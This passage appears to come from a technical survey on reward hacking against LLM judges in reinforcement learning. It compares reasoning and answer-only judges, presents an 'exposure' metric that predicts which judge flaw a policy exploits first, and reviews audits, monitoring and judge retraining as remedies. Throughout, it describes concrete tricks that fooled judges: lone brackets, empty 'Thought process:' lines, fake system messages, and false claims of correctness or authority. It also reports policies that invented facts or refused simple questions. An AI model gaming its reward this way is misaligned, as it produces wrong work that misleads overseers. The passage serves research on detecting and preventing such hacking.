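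Distillation affected the policies far more than its small effect on agreement would suggest. Without it, the policies hacked the reasoning judges much as they hacked the answer-only ones. Two of the 8-billion-parameter judges had the same agreement, 85.99, but the one distilled from the gold judge's reasoning at medium effort produced stronger policies than the one trained without that reasoning.

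Judges that copied longer reasoning from the gold judge trained better policies. The gold judge's low, medium and high effort settings produced rationales averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. But the low-effort judge also agreed less with the gold judge and learned from about 125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others.

Reasoning without this training was not enough. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reasoning judge soon earned higher rewards from it, but their gold scores improved very little.

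### Answer-only judges that trained better story writers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found nearly the opposite. Its gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on readers' votes, gives its verdict without a rationale. The smaller judges were Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, and reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

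Each policy then wrote two new stories per prompt, its judge chose the better one, and the policy trained on that choice with DPO. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of all the training runs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of $D$ points corresponds to this chance of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

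The table compares the highest rating each policy reached with an answer-only judge and with a reasoning judge of the same size. A positive gap means the answer-only judge trained the higher-rated policy. The last column converts the gap into how often that policy's stories should win.

| Policy | Judge | Elo gap (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
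| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, and five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. These intervals reflect only chance variation in the gold judge's recorded comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a second run could give a different gap.

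By the end of training, policies trained by reasoning judges had also fallen further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge showed the classic sign of hacking, as the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy whose reasoning judge had not been trained had a higher gold rating, 542. A larger, 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, perhaps because it learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner.

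More training could make a judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge was right on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step version trained the better policy, so a developer who kept only the most accurate version would have chosen the wrong one.

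Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. For both kinds of judge, training on the gold judge's labels greatly improved accuracy and raised the policy's peak rating. Larger answer-only judges also produced better policies, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was the best for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

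The advantage of answer-only judges may depend on which model compares the stories. In a small follow-up, a different and much larger Qwen model compared stories from the best-rated stage of each policy. Stories from policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%), so the result is inconclusive. They won 17 of 40 (43%) when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 (63%) when they had 14 billion, whereas the gold ratings imply 69% and 82%. The samples are small and the Elo gaps are uncertain, but both results suggest that the gold judge favours these stories more than another judge would.

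### Where the two studies agree

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results don't contradict each other:

| | Liu and colleagues | *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | A trained 32B Qwen model, answer-only |
| Source of the judges' rationales | Copied from the gold judge, then refined by reinforcement learning | The judges' own, shaped by reinforcement learning |
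| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Prompts | General instructions | Creative writing |
| Judges whose policies scored best with the gold judge | Distilled reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

The reasoning judges in the story study weren't trained on any reasoning from their gold judge, because it produces none. Their closest counterparts in the Meta and Yale study are the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also led to hacking. So neither study found that reasoning prevents hacking when a judge is trained only on whether its verdicts are right. The evidence that reasoning judges succeed comes from the distilled judges in the Meta and Yale study. The story study has no equivalent, because its distillation test used a different teacher and didn't train a policy.

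The length of training may also matter. In the Meta and Yale study, the gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably learned their tricks. The main runs in the story study were much shorter and used smaller batches. With longer runs, the policies might have learned an equally effective trick, or the decline might only have continued.

The studies also updated their policies differently. If an answer fools the judge into giving it a 9 while the rest of its group gets 5s, GRPO with pointwise scores pushes the policy strongly toward that answer, whereas DPO counts it as one win. The pairwise test by Liu and colleagues is closer to DPO in this respect because its rewards were also based on wins, and the reasoning judge again trained the policy with the higher gold score.

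### Whether the winning judge was the one most like the gold judge

Similarity to the gold judge could explain the results of both studies. In each, the policy with the highest gold score came from the kind of judge that most resembled the gold judge. In the Meta and Yale study, that judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. In the story study, that judge and the gold judge both gave only answers, and both had learned by imitating labels. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two designs, and neither study tested it.

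Suppose an invented rule raises an answer's score from the training judge from 6 to 9. If the gold judge has the same weakness, its score also rises to 9, and the training looks like a success. If the gold judge isn't fooled by the rule, its score falls to 1, and the training looks like reward hacking, even though the answer and its value to the user are the same in both cases.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises a similar possibility about its own result. When stories become unlike those in the training data, a judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from. If the gold judge and the answer-only judges share those preferences, part of the Elo gap would reflect their similarity rather than the quality of the stories.

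Resemblance between judges doesn't easily explain all of the evidence. With rubrics, an answer-only judge came closer to gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers than any other judge in the study, but its policies still lost the gold judge's approval. For the explanation to hold, resemblance would have to mean making the same mistakes on strange answers, which agreement on ordinary ones doesn't measure. The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, although none of the judges had learned from it. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI, or the weaknesses may be common to language models in general. A shared format can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model in the 80-comparison check was itself an answer-only judge and showed no clear preference for the answer-only side.

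Swapping the gold judges would be a more direct test of whether resemblance explains the results. If it does, an answer-only gold judge should rate the distilled judges' policies lower than gpt-oss-120b did, and a reasoning gold judge should narrow or reverse the gap between the story writers. The story study also suggests comparing its gold judge with the untrained model it came from, on stories from early and late in policy training. If their verdicts grew more alike on the late stories, the gold judge would be reverting to its original preferences.

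### The missing human ratings

Neither study had people rate the policies' answers, so neither shows which judge trained the policy that people would prefer. The Meta and Yale researchers did read some of the refusals and saw that they were useless. In the story study, the researchers measured the gold judge's agreement with readers only on stories written by people. They didn't check whether it still agreed with readers on stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a similar judge.

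A gold judge that compares two stories at a time also can't detect when all the stories are alike. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best stage began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly, though a person who read twenty of them in a row probably wouldn't.

Even on ordinary answers, gpt-oss-120b is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. In *R-Align*'s tests, it chose the labelled answer on 76.5% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but gave an unsound rationale for 37.9% of those correct verdicts. The judges that copied its reasoning may have copied such rationales too. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that an experiment with a gold model measures how far the training judge departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

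Both studies also omit scalar reward models, which most developers would otherwise use, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues included both. How they converted their generative judge's verdicts into rewards determined whether it trained a better maths solver than a scalar model did.

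## Which weaknesses of a judge a policy learns to exploit

The fourth premise in the case for reasoning judges is that a judge stays accurate when someone optimises answers for its score. Many judges have failed this test, but a failed run reveals only the flaw that the policy happened to find. A judge may accept a lone bracket, a fake system message and a wrong sum stated confidently, while the policy learns only one of these tricks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a developer can sometimes predict before training which trick the policy will learn first.

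### How often a flaw earns a reward

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the average number of times this happens per training step the pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts 61% of those, the policy earns about 6 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7. The second pattern looks worse in a test of the judge alone, but the policy has far more chances to learn the first.

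To test this, the researchers collected 14 patterns, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and bare claims that the answer is correct. They measured false-positive rates by having seven judges compare each pattern with the known answers to 471 maths problems. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever produced these patterns unprompted, with only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fitting any of them.

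The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

The main experiment had 36 training runs, three of them with no planted patterns. The judge supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of all answers that used it, were wrong, and that the judge approved rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

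The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest production rate in 2. In the main runs, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Testing the judge alone therefore identifies most of the dangerous flaws, and the policy's habits help determine which ones it exploits first.

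Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so exploitation of a pattern earning 6 rewards a step would begin around step 45.

### Predictions recorded before training

In each of six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions in advance. They chose pairs where exposure pointed to one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the production rate pointed to the other. The table shows one run for each pair.

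| Judge | Pattern | Written by the policy | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
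| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Exposure named the first exploited pattern in all six runs. Each began within the predicted range of steps, though earlier than the central estimate.

Four other runs repeated earlier ones with a rule blocking one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win next in three of them, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth, the fake system message ranked highest by exposure, but a claim of authority, which ranked third, won. The judge accepted the fake message 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% of all the policy's answers it accepted at the start, so the policy gained little by writing it, and the message never spread.

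Exposure does not predict what happens after the first trick spreads. In six runs, a second pattern took off later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge shows why. At the start it accepted about 22% of answers overall, but 69% of those that used "{" and 86% of those that used "Thought process:". Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so using "{" gave little further advantage. "Thought process:" was still above average and had replaced "{" by the end of training.

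### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not occur in any of the 12 runs on easy prompts, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's normalisation accounts for much of the difference. If the judge accepts $k$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets this advantage:

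$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7(8-k)}{8k}}$$

If only one answer in a group of eight is accepted, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, whereas if six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. These values are slightly smaller than in basic GRPO because the study's software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance.

A rejected answer also receives a larger penalty on an easy prompt. Suppose a policy tries a trick that works 61% of the time. On a hard prompt where the judge rejects the other seven answers, the trick's advantage is +2.47 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, because all eight rewards are then equal. The average is +1.51. On an easy prompt where the judge accepts five of the other seven, the advantage is +0.54 if the trick succeeds and −1.21 if it fails. The average is −0.14, so training discourages the trick.

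Leaving out hard prompts would discard useful training signal, because a rare correct answer earns the same large advantage as a rare successful trick. The hard and easy prompts also came partly from different sources, so the evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source.

### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict these flaws well. The table gives percentages for five of the seven judges and for a newer Qwen3.8 model that the researchers tested but did not use for training.

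| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 93.3 | 13 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | 97.9 | 63 | 61 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 98.5 | 0.4 or less | 0.4 or less |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 98.7 | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6, 35B | Not measured | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | Not measured | 0 | 1.5 |

R1-Distill-Verifier is DeepSeek-R1-Distill trained further as a judge. The training made it more accurate, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts, compared with one of three for the original. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the judges' false-positive rates explain the difference.

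Both of these judges reason before their verdicts. The smallest judge, xVerify, writes only "Correct" or "Incorrect", and no policy exploited it, so a judge can resist these patterns without writing a rationale. The comparison is not a fair test of reasoning, because the judges were trained differently and the researchers chose xVerify for its known resistance.

These results all come from one small policy on maths problems with known integer answers, and most of the judges were also small. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than in ordinary data. None of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the rule for choosing among known tricks than for how often such tricks arise naturally.

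### Flaws that nobody planted

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies against judges with no planted tricks. The judges read grade-school maths problems and solutions without a reference answer, and the reward came from their probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

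The table covers a policy with half a billion parameters that initially solved 33% of the test problems. The second column is the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The third shows how the judge's false-positive rate changed by steps 101–150.

| Judge | Separates right from wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
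| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 83% | 27% → 89% | 21% |

The falls under the weaker judges are a sign of harm, but the flat result for the best judge is not, because this policy ended at 32% even with the true answers as the reward.

Here, better judges were harder to exploit, unlike in the comparison of the two DeepSeek-based judges. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation between a judge's initial ability and how thoroughly the policy fooled it was −0.69. The results probably differ because the initial test here contained ordinary wrong solutions, which the policy also learned to use to fool the judges. A test of ordinary solutions doesn't measure whether a judge accepts lone brackets.

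As with the fake system message, training reinforces a fault only if it scores higher than the policy's other answers, so a fault that the judge merely overlooks may not spread. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies against two scalar reward models, neither of which checked facts. The one based on Qwen scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and its policies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The one based on Llama rewarded a show of diligence, and its policies left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither model penalised or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and such agreement did not increase.

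### Auditing the judge and blocking patterns

Before training, a developer can test the judge on known tricks and sample the policy's answers to estimate the risk that the policy will exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers in one training run. The estimate applies only to that combination of judge, policy and prompts, so the developer needs to repeat the audit if any of them changes.

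Fine-tuning data are also worth checking, because the policy can learn a trick from them that it would otherwise almost never try. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the reasoning examples used to fine-tune six models contained hacking, and two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Blocking one pattern of exploitation may only lead the policy to another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had prevailed in a run, the first exploitation came just 10 or 20 steps later. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar problem with a 3-billion-parameter judge that rewarded long and repetitive replies. Other hacks appeared after the researchers added filters and a reward based on length.

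A broader check that isn't tied to any one task can work better. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to insert strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept failed tasks. Adding a general style check stopped this.

### Watching a measure outside the reward

An audit covers only the tricks that a developer thought to test. To catch others, the developer can have a gold judge grade the policy's answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, with a gold judge from a different model family than the training judge. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap can arise simply because one judge is always more generous by the same amount.

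*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a panel of reference judges unanimously rejects the credit a policy has newly won on individual criteria. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, this rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. But a gold judge can have the same weaknesses as the training judge, as happened with the policy that learned to refuse harmless requests.

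Where an exact checker exists, it avoids that problem, provided the developer looks at the right metric. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies to explain decisions made by access rules, while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. One flawed reward led the policy to pad its explanations with extra citations, as the researchers had predicted. On a set of real rules, the padding did not show up in the overall accuracy score.

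Some developers can run a stronger check on a fraction of the answers and use the results in the reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to choose which answers to check on programming problems where the policy could cheat by supplying its own tests. A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass, which is also why tricks gain more on hard prompts. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. Under the same budget rule, checking groups in random order used about twice as many checks, and 36% to 52% of answers were still hacks late in training.

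The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. A pass received a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group contains only hacks and failures, lowering every hack to 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues gave caught hacks −2.5, which reverses the original advantages and teaches the policy to avoid hacks.

Wang and colleagues varied how often they checked in their experiments with scalar reward models, while holding the expected fine constant. Frequent checks with mild fines worked better than rare checks with severe ones, which barely improved on no checks at all.

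### Updating the judge during training

The more ambitious remedy is to retrain the judge on the policy's new answers, so that it learns to reject tricks as they appear. Doing this once may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a scalar reward model built from psychologists' preferences. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and many had other repeated habits. The researchers retrained the reward model on its original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that contrasted good replies with replies showing these habits. A new policy hacked the retrained model too, mostly in different ways. The retrained model's accuracy on fixed pairs was 78.6%, almost the same as before, so that test did not reveal that either version could be hacked.

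Repeated correction worked better. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers and could add a written penalty for a habit that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. A smaller judge then checked every answer against the current list, with half a point deducted for each match. The policy's final score on a counselling benchmark was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. On creative writing it was 60.5, compared with 54.8 for a policy that had come to use the word "galactic" in nearly all its stories. This method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several answers.

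Other methods train the judge continuously. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to distinguish the policy's current answers from reference answers, and the policy earns reward when the judge mistakes its answer for a reference. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a similar judge. Because the judge can forget how to detect the policy's earlier tricks, the researchers train it on a mixture of recent and earlier answers. The judge can also become so accurate that the policy rarely fools it and learns little, so they update it only when its accuracy falls below a threshold. Both methods need reference answers, and a judge trained this way learns to recognize resemblance to a reference rather than correctness. *Right in the Right Way* uses a separate verifier to check correctness and counts the judge's score only for answers that pass.

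Fully retraining the reward model in every round takes so much compute that *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls it "computationally prohibitive". To use less compute, the paper gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states and trains only a small added component. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step, using the reward model's own scores to divide the policy's new answers into good and bad examples. This requires no new labels, but if the reward model already overrates a trick, its scores may put answers that use the trick among the good examples.

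Retraining a reward model can strengthen the errors it should remove. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy's answers determine the reward model's next training set, but ordinary training ignores that influence, so the policy can fill the data with low-quality, high-scoring answers that push the reward model further toward the same mistake. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They add a penalty for answers that would shift the reward model in this way, and report better results with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

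A new version of a judge therefore needs the same tests as the old one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which uses a safety judge to train policies, sets out a procedure for each update. The developer repeats the tests on fixed answers, checks that the confidence threshold chosen for the old version still works, and examines training runs that use the new version.
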